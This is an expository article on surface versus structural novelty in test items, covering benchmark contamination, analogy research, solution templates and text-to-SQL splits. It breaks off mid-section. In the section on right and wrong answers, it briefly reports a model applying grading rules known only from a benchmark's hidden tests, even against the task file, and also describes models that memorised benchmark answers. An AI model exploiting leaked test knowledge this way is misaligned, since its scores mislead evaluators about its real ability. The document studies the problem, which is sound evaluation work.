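# Surface Novelty and Structural Novelty in Test Items

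## What it means for a test item to be new

A test item is one question or task in a test, together with a correct answer or a way of checking answers. Teachers, examination boards and people who evaluate AI systems keep writing new items because a right answer to a repeated one may show only that the examinee remembers it. An item can be new in two ways. It has surface novelty if it differs from earlier items only in its surface features, which are the wording, story, names and numbers that a writer can change without changing how anyone solves the item. It has structural novelty if solving it takes a structure (a set of relations and steps) that the earlier material does not contain. Good results on items with only surface novelty support a much weaker conclusion than good results on structurally novel ones, and it is often hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

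### Why a repeated item proves little

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who each score 92% on the same exam. One worked through every question and the other had seen the answer key, but no one could tell which was which from the scores alone.

AI systems are often in the position of the second student. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text, its training data, to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions. Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers end up on web pages that become part of the training data.

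Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some models had memorised benchmark questions. They gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the right answers, though none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and copied one programming exercise down to the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of the GSM8K questions. When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score can't be taken as the model's real ability, because it could probably have solved many of the memorised questions anyway, though nobody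 can tell how many.

Developers usually guard against leaks by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in a benchmark and deleting them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a report on a translated training corpus, credits OpenAI's GPT-3 models with making this standard practice. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical version. The software converts the benchmark text to lower case, splits it into words, drops very common words and lists every run of 13 consecutive words in what remains. It discards runs that are boilerplate, such as exam instructions, and runs that also occur in the part of the benchmark meant for training, then searches the training data for the rest. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compiled the procedures that nine model releases disclose and found run lengths from 10 to 20 words.

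### One example, four kinds of item

Suppose a pupil's exercise book contains only one problem: "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8; how many are left?" The pupil multiplies the number of boxes by the number of pencils in each and subtracts the number given away: 3 × 12 − 8 = 28. Now the teacher wants a new question for the test.

The teacher could describe a theatre with 5 rows of 14 seats, 9 of them broken, and ask how many seats people can use. The story and all the numbers have changed, but the pupil still multiplies and then subtracts, 5 × 14 − 9 = 61. The two problems are isomorphic items, meaning that their surfaces differ but their solutions match step for step. Or the teacher could keep Ana and her pencils and ask, "Ana has some boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 and has 28 left; how many boxes?" This reads almost like the original, but the pupil has to work backwards,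 adding first and then dividing, (28 + 8) / 12 = 3.

A question about handshakes can differ from the pencil problem in both subject and method. Suppose nine guests at a dinner each shake hands once with every other guest, and the pupil must find the total number of handshakes. Each guest shakes eight hands, but 9 × 8 counts every handshake twice, so the answer is 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. The pencil problem involves no double counting, so it gives the pupil no practice in correcting for it.

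| Surface | Structure | Item | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8; how many are left? (repeated) | 3 × 12 − 8 = 28 |
| New | Familiar | A theatre has 5 rows of 14 seats, 9 of them broken; how many can people use? | 5 × 14 − 9 = 61 |
| Familiar | New | Ana has some boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 and has 28 left; how many boxes? | (28 + 8) / 12 = 3 |
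| New | New | Nine guests each shake hands once with every other guest; how many handshakes? | 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 |

String matching sorts these items badly. The original question has 15 words and therefore only three runs of 13. All three include the number of boxes, so changing 3 to 4 leaves no matching run. The *MixtureVitae* procedure first drops words like "has", "of" and "and", which leaves the question too short for even one run. A much stricter check, on runs of four words, would flag the reversed question, because it shares "boxes of 12 pencils" with the original, and would let the theatre question through. Yet the reversed question is the one with a new structure, and the theatre question keeps the original's.

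The shortfall is large on real data too, even for plain rewordings. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared sixteen collections of maths training problems with six benchmarks and had two reviewers judge a sample of the possible matches. On collections not used to tune the method, exact matching found 7% of the overlaps the reviewers confirmed. Adding rules for overlapping word sequences raised that to 30%, but about three in ten of the pairs flagged this way were false alarms. Some developers have therefore added a language model to check possible matches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used two similarity measures to shortlist suspicious pairs, had a language model judge each pair, and found matches for 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

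Even with better detection, researchers still have to decide what should count as a match. Xin thinks it is a mistake to delete a training problem only because it shares a template with a test item, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The theatre question may well be a duplicate of the question about Ana's pencils under the second rule, but Xin's rule would keep it in the training data. I don't think either rule is wrong, because deleting every related problem would remove useful training material, while keeping them all would change what we can conclude from a score.

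### New relative to what

The labels in the table hold only for a pupil whose book contains the one pencil problem. Novelty is relative to a reference set, the earlier material against which someone judges the item, and a different set can reverse the judgment. The handshake problem is structurally new compared with Ana's pencil problem, but familiar to anyone who has studied a textbook on counting. Structural novelty also depends on the level of description, which is how much detail someone keeps when comparing two solutions. Someone who records only "two steps of arithmetic" will see nothing new in the reversed pencil problem.

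For a mathematics contest, the natural reference set is the problems from past contests, and for a language model it is the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The maths portion started from about 250 million distinct problems, more than 80% of them produced automatically. Probably none of the four items in the table would be structurally new to a model trained on this corpus. Few models are this well documented. Evaluators outside the company generally cannot inspect a model's training data, so a claim that an item is new to the model is often a guess.

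Test makers try to prevent earlier exposure from inflating scores by keeping their items secret. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only one kind of exposure. A private benchmark in clinical genomics may be based on published case reports that are already in the training data. A newly written word problem may follow a pattern so common in training that, in their words, "the item is new, but the template is not". A system with web access can also find answers during the test, so its reference set has to include whatever it can access while it works.

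### What right and wrong answers can show

A pupil who answers 28 to the original question may have calculated it or remembered it. A wrong answer is more informative because it suggests that the pupil could do neither, although a careless slip or a faulty answer key could also cause an answer to be marked wrong.

Remembering 28 from the pencil question won't help a pupil get 61 on the theatre question, so a right answer there is evidence that the pupil can apply the method to other material, though not that the pupil could have found it unaided. If the pupil gets the pencils right and the seats wrong, the obvious explanation is that the pupil memorised the pencil answer. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class this kind of unstable success as a failure distinct from plain inability. But a single pair of items settles little, because the pupil may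 simply find 5 × 14 harder than 3 × 12. An evaluator therefore needs many variants with numbers of comparable size.

With the reversed question, it matters which wrong answer a pupil gives. A pupil who writes 28, or who multiplies and subtracts again, has probably followed the old problem. One who only divides 28 by 12 has seen that the calculation runs backwards but left out a step. A right answer can also mislead, because 3 is the number of boxes in the original problem and a pupil could copy it from memory. Leaving Ana with 52 pencils instead of 28 changes the answer to 5, so copying the 3 no longer works.

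Similar ambiguities arise with language models. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions, and scores fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The models may have relied on familiar tasks, or the alterations may have happened to make the tasks harder, and comparing averages cannot distinguish these explanations. A result by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, which Qin and colleagues also discuss, is closer to the case of the pupil who writes 28. Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated grading rules that existed only in a benchmark's hidden tests, and it kept applying such a rule even when a task file contradicted it.

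A right answer to the handshake question is the best evidence of the four that the pupil can work out a solution. This depends on the reference set, however, because the item was not new if an older sister had already taught the pupil the trick. The teacher can learn very little from a wrong answer, because both the setting and the method are unfamiliar. To find out which of them caused the trouble, the teacher could pose a problem about pencils that also needs the halving step, such as how many different pairs Ana can make from nine pencils of different colours.

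### Novelty is not difficulty

Whether an item is new depends on what the reference set contains, not on how hard it is to get the answer right, so a low success rate does not by itself show that the items are new. The handshake problem with three guests instead of nine is still structurally new to the pupil, who can solve it by naming the three pairs. A pencil problem with 48,317 boxes of 9,264 pencils each has the structure the pupil practised, but many pupils will get it wrong without a calculator.

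*K2-Horizon* contains the same mismatch on a large scale. Its developers looked at the maths problems that had drawn the longest solutions from two language models, expecting to find the hardest ones. Most were requests to check whether a large number is prime or to find its prime factors. Such requests made up only 4% of the collection's 250 million problems, but they accounted for 59% of one model's attempts that ran over the length limit and 70% of the other's. Since 4% is still about ten million problems, a model trained on this collection has met the task very often, even though each new number is laborious to test.

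Novel test items tend to be more difficult, so novelty and difficulty are easy to confuse. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for equivalents of problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found them more often for the easier problems. If a model solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones, the cause may therefore be either the difficulty of the hard problems or their novelty. To find out which, an evaluator would have to compare problems with the same difficulty rating, some with an equivalent in the training data and some without.

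## How people notice, and miss, shared structure between problems

An item can be hard even for someone who already knows how to solve it, because they may not notice that the old solution applies. In the 1970s, psychologists studied this using pairs of puzzles with different stories but the same rules. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, then used an open-ended medical problem, and their method became the standard.

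### The tumour and the fortress

The problem came from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy it, but they would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants proposed this, both after prompting.

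Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Roads radiate from the fortress, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides the army and sends each group down a different road, and they all arrive together.

In one experiment, 8% of the students who saw only the medical problem proposed converging rays. Among students who first read the fortress story and were told it might help, 76% did, counting incomplete versions of the answer.

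A later experiment tested what happens without the note. Students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, for what they believed was a study of recall. Then they tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who read a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 (92%) found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 (20%) who got no hint. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. The hint did not say which story to use or how, so the students evidently had the solution in memory and could apply it, but most didn't think to use it without a hint.

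These groups were small, and the proportion of people who find the solution without a hint varies. When Gick and Holyoak left out the two irrelevant stories, 41% of 17 students found it before any hint. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, gave typical solution rates of about 10% with no story, 30% with the story and 75% with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later replicated the advantage of the hint.

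Most students who had just memorised the fortress story failed the tumour problem, even though its structure was not new to them. A wrong answer on a test is therefore not proof that the examinee never learned the solution.

### What the two problems have in common

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory, which explains what it means for two situations to share a structure. It divides a situation into objects, attributes and relations. The fortress and the army are objects. An attribute describes one object (the fortress is large), and a relation connects two or more (the army attacks the fortress). Higher-order relations connect other relations (the general divides the army *because* the whole army cannot use one road).

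An analogy pairs each object in one situation with one object in the other so that the relations carry over, whatever the objects themselves are like. The fortress story and the tumour problem match as follows:

| Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Fortress in the centre of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| Whole army | High-intensity rays |
| Small groups of soldiers | Low-intensity rays |
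| The whole army cannot attack along one road | Intense rays cannot travel along one path |
| One small group cannot take the fortress | One weak ray cannot destroy the tumour |
| Groups converge on the fortress at the same time | Weak rays converge on the tumour at the same time |

Two situations usually share many isolated relations, so Gentner added a principle of systematicity, which holds that people prefer to match whole systems of relations tied together by causes or other higher-order relations. The relations must also be connected in the same way. In an abstract example from *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), A causes B and B causes C. A case where x causes y and y causes z matches this. A case where x causes y and z causes x also has two causal links, but they are connected differently.

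To test whether the reasons behind a solution matter, Gick and Holyoak wrote a second story about the general. He now has to stage a parade that people can see and hear throughout the country, with no mines and no enemy to overcome. The story describes how he divides the army in nearly the same words as before. With a hint, 49% of the students who read the parade story found the converging rays, against 76% for the fortress story. A similar solution helped somewhat by itself, and it helped more when it solved a similar problem.

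Even the fortress story is an imperfect match for the radiation problem. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue. Gick and Holyoak point out that this mismatch disappears in a more abstract summary, in which a direct attack at full strength is impossible. Whether the two problems have the same structure therefore depends on how abstractly they are described.

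### What brings an earlier problem to mind

Holyoak and Koh treat swapping the tumour for a fortress as only a surface change, because both are targets in the middle of something. Giving the hospital only one ray machine would change the structure, because rays could no longer converge on the tumour.

Holyoak and Koh's first experiment used students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students read in a laboratory about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would shatter the glass, and a weak one would do nothing. With no hint, 81% of the 21 students suggested converging lasers, compared with 10% of 10 students who had used other textbooks. Holyoak and Koh thought the rate was so high most likely because the two problems also look alike, since a laser is much more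 like an X-ray than an army is. In a second experiment they varied surface and structure separately. Both affected whether students thought of the earlier problem unprompted, but structure mattered more than surface for whether they could use it after a hint.

Brian Ross found a similar split in studies of probability teaching, which Gentner and colleagues summarise. Ross taught six principles, each through its own story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. A familiar story line in a test problem helped students if it had been used to teach the principle they needed, and hurt them if it had been used to teach a different one. In a later study, similar story lines made people much more likely to recall the earlier problem but had little effect on whether they applied the principle correctly.

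Gentner and colleagues separated recall from judgment more thoroughly and used many more stories. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 such stories and 12 fillers. A week later they read 20 new stories, each related to one of the originals, and wrote down any old story that came to mind. Other students rated, from 1 to 5, how well someone could infer what happens in one story from the other, which Gentner and colleagues called soundness.

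| New story, for the Karla example | Similar characters and objects | Same causal plot | Old story recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eagle gives feathers to a hunter who missed, and he promises peace | Yes | Yes | 56% | 4.41 |
| An eagle gives feathers to a hunter, who then shoots her with them | Yes | No | 53% | 2.70 |
| A country sells computers to an attacker whose missiles missed, and it promises peace | No | Yes | 12% | 4.16 |
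| A country sells computers to a neighbour, which then uses them to attack it | No | No | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters and objects raised recall by 44 percentage points, while a matching plot raised it by only 3. Soundness depended almost entirely on the plot. A matching plot did help recall in the first experiment, with students at MIT, who recalled 44% of the originals when the stories matched in plot but not characters, and 25% when they matched in neither. Recall was still much higher for surface matches, at 78%.

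To test whether students had forgotten the plots after a week, Gentner and colleagues showed new students two eagle stories and asked which better matched the one they had read. They chose the one with the right plot 82% of the time, so they had remembered it. Students who instead chose between two country stories, about computers and missiles, picked the right plot only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, so these stories did not remind them of the plot they had in memory.

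To explain this, Gentner and colleagues built a two-stage computer model of memory called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage counts how often each concept occurs in the new story and in every stored one. It scores each stored story by multiplying the two counts for each concept and adding up the products, then keeps the story with the highest score and any within 10% of it. This is quick, but it ignores who does what to whom, so "the hawk attacks the hunter" and "the hunter attacks the hawk" get the same score. The second stage lines up the relations, but only for the stories that the first stage kept. As a result, the model often discards a good analogy in different vocabulary before comparing any structure. The same could happen in the search of Nemotron 3.5's training data, which also began with a shortlist based on similarity.

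### Expertise and comparison

Experts are better than novices at noticing shared structure, at least when the problems are in front of them. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law they would use, such as conservation of energy. An expert could therefore group a block on a ramp with a weight on a spring when a novice would separate them.

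Sorting tasks show how people judge problems in front of them, but they don't test which problems people would recall. Laura Novick's 1988 study of mathematicians, which Gentner and colleagues also describe, suggests that expertise helps less with recall than with sorting. Both experts and novices often thought first of an earlier problem that was only superficially similar, but the experts rejected it faster.

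Comparing examples can help non-experts. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak gave some students a second story, about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people all throw buckets of water at once, and asked how it resembled the story of the general. These students solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read only one relevant story. Gick and Holyoak concluded that comparison helps people form a schema, a general description of the solution that leaves out the soldiers and the water.

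Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, found that reading the second story was not enough without comparing the two. Before a hint, 47% of students who read and compared both stories found the solution, against 16% of those who read both and only summarised them. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, so comparing had helped students notice the connection but not apply it.

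The benefit did not last. In the next experiment, students filled in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour before they saw the tumour problem, and only 11% of those who had compared stories solved it unprompted. After a week and a change of room, the figure was 7%. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got better results after a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about their solutions, and rewording the tumour problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories. The rewording works a little like a hint, so this is weaker evidence of unaided recall. Still, two decades later Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) described comparison during learning as the best-established way to help people apply what they know to situations with the same structure.

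### Analogies outside the laboratory

Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist who observed scientists in their laboratories, argued that experiments like these make people look worse at analogy than they are. He and Isabelle Blanchette asked students to come up with their own analogies for a dispute about cutting public deficits. Most of the analogies came from subjects other than politics and economics, and shared the dispute's structure rather than its surface details. Blanchette and Dunbar also found many such analogies in newspaper coverage of Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence.

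This is good evidence that people can retrieve distant analogies, but it doesn't show how often they miss them. A journalist can pick any suitable comparison from a lifetime of experience, while Gick and Holyoak's students had to think of one particular story. A count of published analogies also leaves out those that never occurred to anyone. However, students in the laboratory studies had usually read the material only once and knew little about the subject, both of which make a shared structure harder to recognise.

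Whether people see the analogy before or after the problem may also matter. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people a useful analogy after they had got stuck on a problem. The participants used these cues without being told they were relevant, and solved problems at a higher rate than they did after irrelevant tasks. Gick and Holyoak had tried a similar order with the tumour problem and found no advantage. In their study, 35% solved the problem when the story came second and 41% when it came first. Christensen and Schunn used different puzzles, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to give one general rate at which people notice shared structure.

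### How far knowledge has to travel

Psychologists call the use of old learning in a new situation transfer, and describe it as near or far. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, argued that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They proposed six dimensions of context on which learning and test can differ:

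| Dimension | A nearer case | A farther case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Two problems in biology | Biology and economics |
| Physical context | The same classroom | School and home |
| Time | The same session | Years later |
| Function | Two school exercises | A school exercise and a game |
| Social context | Working alone both times | Alone, then in a group |
| Modality | Two written tests | A written test and a practical task |

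Barnett and Ceci also distinguished three aspects of what transfers. The first is the skill itself, which ranges from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The second is how researchers measure improvement, for instance by speed, accuracy or choice of approach. The third is how much the person has to remember without help. Carrying out a known method is much easier than also having to recall it and realise that it fits.

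On this scheme, the fortress story is far from the tumour problem in subject but near in almost everything else, because students read both on paper in one session. The lightbulb problem is nearer to the tumour problem in subject but farther in time and place. The closer subject may be why students solved the lightbulb problem unprompted after several days more often than they solved the tumour problem after a few minutes. Far transfer also differs from structural novelty, since moving an exam to another building makes the transfer farther on one dimension without changing the items.

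### Story analogies as a test for language models

Most story tests for language models demand the least of memory, because they present all the stories at once and ask which ones are analogous. They are comparable to the soundness ratings or to Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's sorting task, not to solving the tumour problem without a hint. A good score shows that a model can recognise shared structure between texts in its prompt, but not whether it would use a structurally similar example from its training data.

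Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, used 18 of the story sets from Gentner and colleagues' 1993 work. In one, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office after he raises his own salary and refuses to raise hers. The model has to choose the better analogy from two stories about a sailor and a captain. In both, the sailor attacks the captain's cabin and the captain takes a holiday while the crew stays on board, but the attack is revenge for the holiday in only one of them. People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82% and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored 85%. Their scores rose to 89% and 92%, respectively, when they first wrote themselves hints about the stories.

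The test may be easier than it looks. Inani and colleagues also tried BERT, an older model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and picked the story whose numbers were closest to the original's. This method got 78% right without explicitly matching causes, where guessing would get 50%. The models also did poorly on different items than people did. Only the small GPT-4o-mini's pattern of successes correlated significantly with people's, although 18 items are too few to establish much.

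Changes in order or wording easily lowered earlier models' accuracy. In a 2024 study by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, which Inani and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose the right story 89% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second. Rewording the right story to look less like the original story lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%.

Other tests include a wrong answer that resembles the original on the surface but differs in structure. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the story with the more similar setting ends in a rejection instead of a reward, and the true analogy comes from another area of life. They cite earlier work in which models did as well as people on analogies with similar surfaces but often did worse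 than chance on distant ones.

Newer models do much better on stories from the same collection. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models score 20 candidate stories on how closely each paralleled a given story. True matches illustrated the same proverb as the given story. Some of the matches and some of the wrong answers resembled it on the surface, and others did not. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, ranked a true match above a wrong answer 89% of the time. Two small Llama 3 models did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. These figures combine near and distant analogies, so some of the weakness on distant ones could remain.

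Khojasteh and colleagues tried to make the structure explicit. Their system uses a language model to split each story into events and describe every event in general terms. It then looks for the best one-to-one match between the events of two stories, much as structure-mapping theory suggests. "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload" and, more abstractly, "struggle", which can match the loss of a relationship in another story. The abstract descriptions consistently improved the system's choices, and it did as well as or better than language models that judged the stories directly. Choosing how abstract to make the descriptions remained a problem.

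Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) looked inside smaller models in *The Curious Case of Analogies* and found signs of a similar matching process. They gave each model a story, a true analogy and a distractor that used many of the same nouns, and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders. When a model chose correctly, its internal representations of the two analogous stories lined up more closely, even though the stories shared few words.

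In the same work, Lee and colleagues examined shorter analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell", using only facts the models already knew. Some failures occurred because the model had not identified the relation "author of". Replacing the first pair with one from an analogy the model had solved changed its answer in at most 38.4% of failed cases, which suggests that it often had trouble applying the relation as well. People given a hint about the fortress story rarely had trouble with this second step.

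## Defining shared structure by solution template

Two problems with written solutions can be considered structurally the same if they have the same solution template, which is the solution with its names and numbers replaced by variables. This rule is simpler than comparing two stories, which requires deciding how abstractly to describe them.

### Making a template

"A baker makes 150 rolls, keeps 6 and packs the rest in bags of 8. How many bags does she fill?" The solution is (150 − 6) / 8 = 18. A solution template replaces each quantity with a variable, numbered in the order the quantities appear in the question. Here 150 is d₁, 6 is d₂ and 8 is d₃, so the template is (d₁ − d₂) / d₃.

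Now suppose a school has 95 pupils, 5 of them are ill, and the others go on a trip in minibuses that each carry 15. The school needs (95 − 5) / 15 = 6 minibuses. The template is again (d₁ − d₂) / d₃, so the two items are isomorphic.

A writer who wants more items from this template has to restrict the numbers. The first must be larger than the second, and the division must give a whole number. Otherwise the solver has to round down in one problem and up in the other, and the solutions no longer match. With 153 rolls, the formula gives 18.375 and the baker fills 18 bags, but with 100 pupils it gives about 6.3 and the school needs 7 minibuses. The story adds other restrictions. For example, a minibus can't carry 400 pupils. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, used templates with such conditions to produce variants of school arithmetic problems.

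### Radicals and incidentals

Templates are useful to test developers because a computer can fill them in. Gierl and Lai (2025), in *Module 34 Automated Item Generation*, call such a template an item model. They compare it to a mould and say that one model can yield hundreds or even thousands of items.

*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example for eleven-year-olds. Ann pays $1,525 for a square lawn at $45 per square metre, and the pupil must find the length of its side, √(1525 / 45) ≈ 5.8 metres. The payment and the price are "incidentals", surface features that the developer can change without affecting difficulty. The shape of the lawn is a "radical", a feature that affects difficulty. If the lawn is circular, the pupil must find its radius, which means dividing by π before taking the square root. The item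 model therefore needs a constraint that links two of its slots, so that "circular" always comes with "radius" and "square" with "side length".

Test developers define radicals and incidentals by their effect on difficulty, so the two terms do not correspond exactly to structure and surface. The size of the numbers, for instance, would be a radical if it made a problem harder, even though the template stays the same. Developers use difficulty because they want to give examinees different items and still compare their scores, without trying out every item first. They are partly guessing when they call a feature incidental. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) defines incidentals as characteristics that developers assume have no influence on difficulty, and Gierl and colleagues concede that few theories of how people solve test items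 are detailed enough to predict difficulty.

### Counting equation templates

Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022), in *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, describe some early programs that collected equation templates from solved maths word problems and tried to fit each new problem to one of them. These programs failed when a problem needed a template they had not collected. A test with few templates can hide this weakness, so Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2020), in *Ape210K*, counted the templates in their dataset of Chinese primary-school maths problems and compared it with earlier datasets.

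| Collection | Problems | Templates | Problems per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alg514 | 514 | 28 | 18.4 |
| Math23K | 23,160 | 2,187 | 10.6 |
| Ape210K | 210,488 | 56,532 | 3.7 |

In one Ape210K problem, a cage holds chickens and rabbits with 274 feet in total, and the pupil must find the number of chickens given that there are 23 more chickens than rabbits. The recorded solution is (274 + 23 × 4) / (2 + 4) = 61, and its template is (d₁ + d₂ × 4) / (2 + 4). The 2 and the 4 stay in the template because the problem doesn't state how many feet each animal has. If the rabbits were replaced with spiders, the 4s would become 8s and the problem would have a new template, although the reasoning is the same.

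The count may be too high for another reason. Zhao and colleagues used a program to extract equations from teachers' written explanations, and when it found none, they recorded the bare answer as the equation. A problem with the answer 61 could then have "x = 61" as its template, which doesn't show how to solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network on 200,488 of the problems, and no other maths problems, then tested it on 5,000 more. It solved 70.2% of them. Its accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% on the ten most common templates, but was only 49.1% on problems whose template occurred once. These made up 44% of the problems. Zhao and colleagues must have counted occurrences within the test set, because 44% of the whole collection would be about 93,000 problems, more than there are templates. A template that occurs once among 5,000 test problems could easily occur dozens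 of times in training, so the 49.1% doesn't measure the network's accuracy on new templates.

However, the training problems cover only 54,425 of the 56,532 templates, so at least 2,107 of the 10,000 problems set aside for tuning and testing had a template that was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy on those problems. Rare templates may also be longer than common ones, and the network solved only 47.4% of the problems with long templates, so length could account for some of the drop.

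### Splitting by question or by query

Two years earlier, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, had tested programs on new templates directly. The programs had to translate English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Researchers usually divided the question-query pairs at random into training and test sets, a method the paper calls a question split. A program might then be trained on a question about which states border Texas and tested on the same question about Massachusetts. The two queries are identical except for the state's name.

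Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed a query split instead. They replaced the names and values in every query with variables, treated queries that then matched as the same query, and kept all the questions for each query in the same set. They also built a deliberately limited program that could only pick a query template from the training set and fill in its slots. The table compares its accuracy with that of a neural network that could compose new queries and copy words from the question.

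| Data | Template filling, question split | Template filling, query split | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| Restaurants | 95% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Scholar (publications) | 52% | 0% | 59% | 5% |

The template-filling program was bound to score zero there because it could not produce a new template. Its scores on the question split are more informative because they show how well a program can do on the usual test without composing any new query. On the question split of the Advising data, it beat every other system in the comparison.

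The neural network could compose new queries but often didn't. On the query split of Advising, it got 5 of 705 questions right, and for 675 of the 700 it got wrong, it wrote a query that matched the template of some other question. A pupil makes a similar mistake by multiplying and subtracting again when the pencil problem is reversed.

On a smaller dataset, Academic, the same network scored 81% on the question split and 74% on the query split. Few questions in Academic share a query, so the two splits were already similar, but 74% is still far higher than the network scored elsewhere. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that the queries were easy to assemble from familiar parts. A program that has learned to find papers by an author and papers in a journal may need only to combine the two. A template can therefore be new as a whole even though every part is familiar, and a simple check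 for matching templates can't distinguish it from a template with unfamiliar parts.

The result also depends on what the researcher replaces with variables. WikiSQL, a large dataset of automatically generated questions, has 77,840 different queries if only names and values become variables. If the names of tables and columns do too, 488 patterns remain, and one of them covers more than half of the dataset. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses this stricter rule to divide its data. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another approach, testing on databases that do not occur in training. The tables and columns are then new, but the same patterns can recur. Researchers also kept using the original query split for large language models, for instance in *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), as a precaution against memorised queries.

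### The same steps in different sciences

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built pairs of science problems that were meant to need the same reasoning but different knowledge, so that even the formulas changed. They used the pairs to test whether a language model's "reasoning mode", in which it works through a problem at length before answering, improves its reasoning or helps it recall facts.

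Two problems form an isomorphic pair, by their definition, if they meet four conditions. They come from different sciences, they belong to the same structure type, and they have no required knowledge in common. Finally, it must be possible to match each piece of knowledge in one solution with a piece in the other, so that swapping them turns the first solution into the second. Abdaljalil and colleagues used five structure types, all with solutions of three to five steps:

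| Structure type | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| Formula recall and substitution | Recalls a law, inserts the given values and calculates |
| Unit conversion chain | Converts a quantity through several units |
| Conservation law | Uses the fact that energy, mass, charge or momentum stays constant |
| Proportional reasoning | Finds an unknown quantity from a ratio |
| Two-step causal chain | Reasons that A causes B and B causes C, without calculating |

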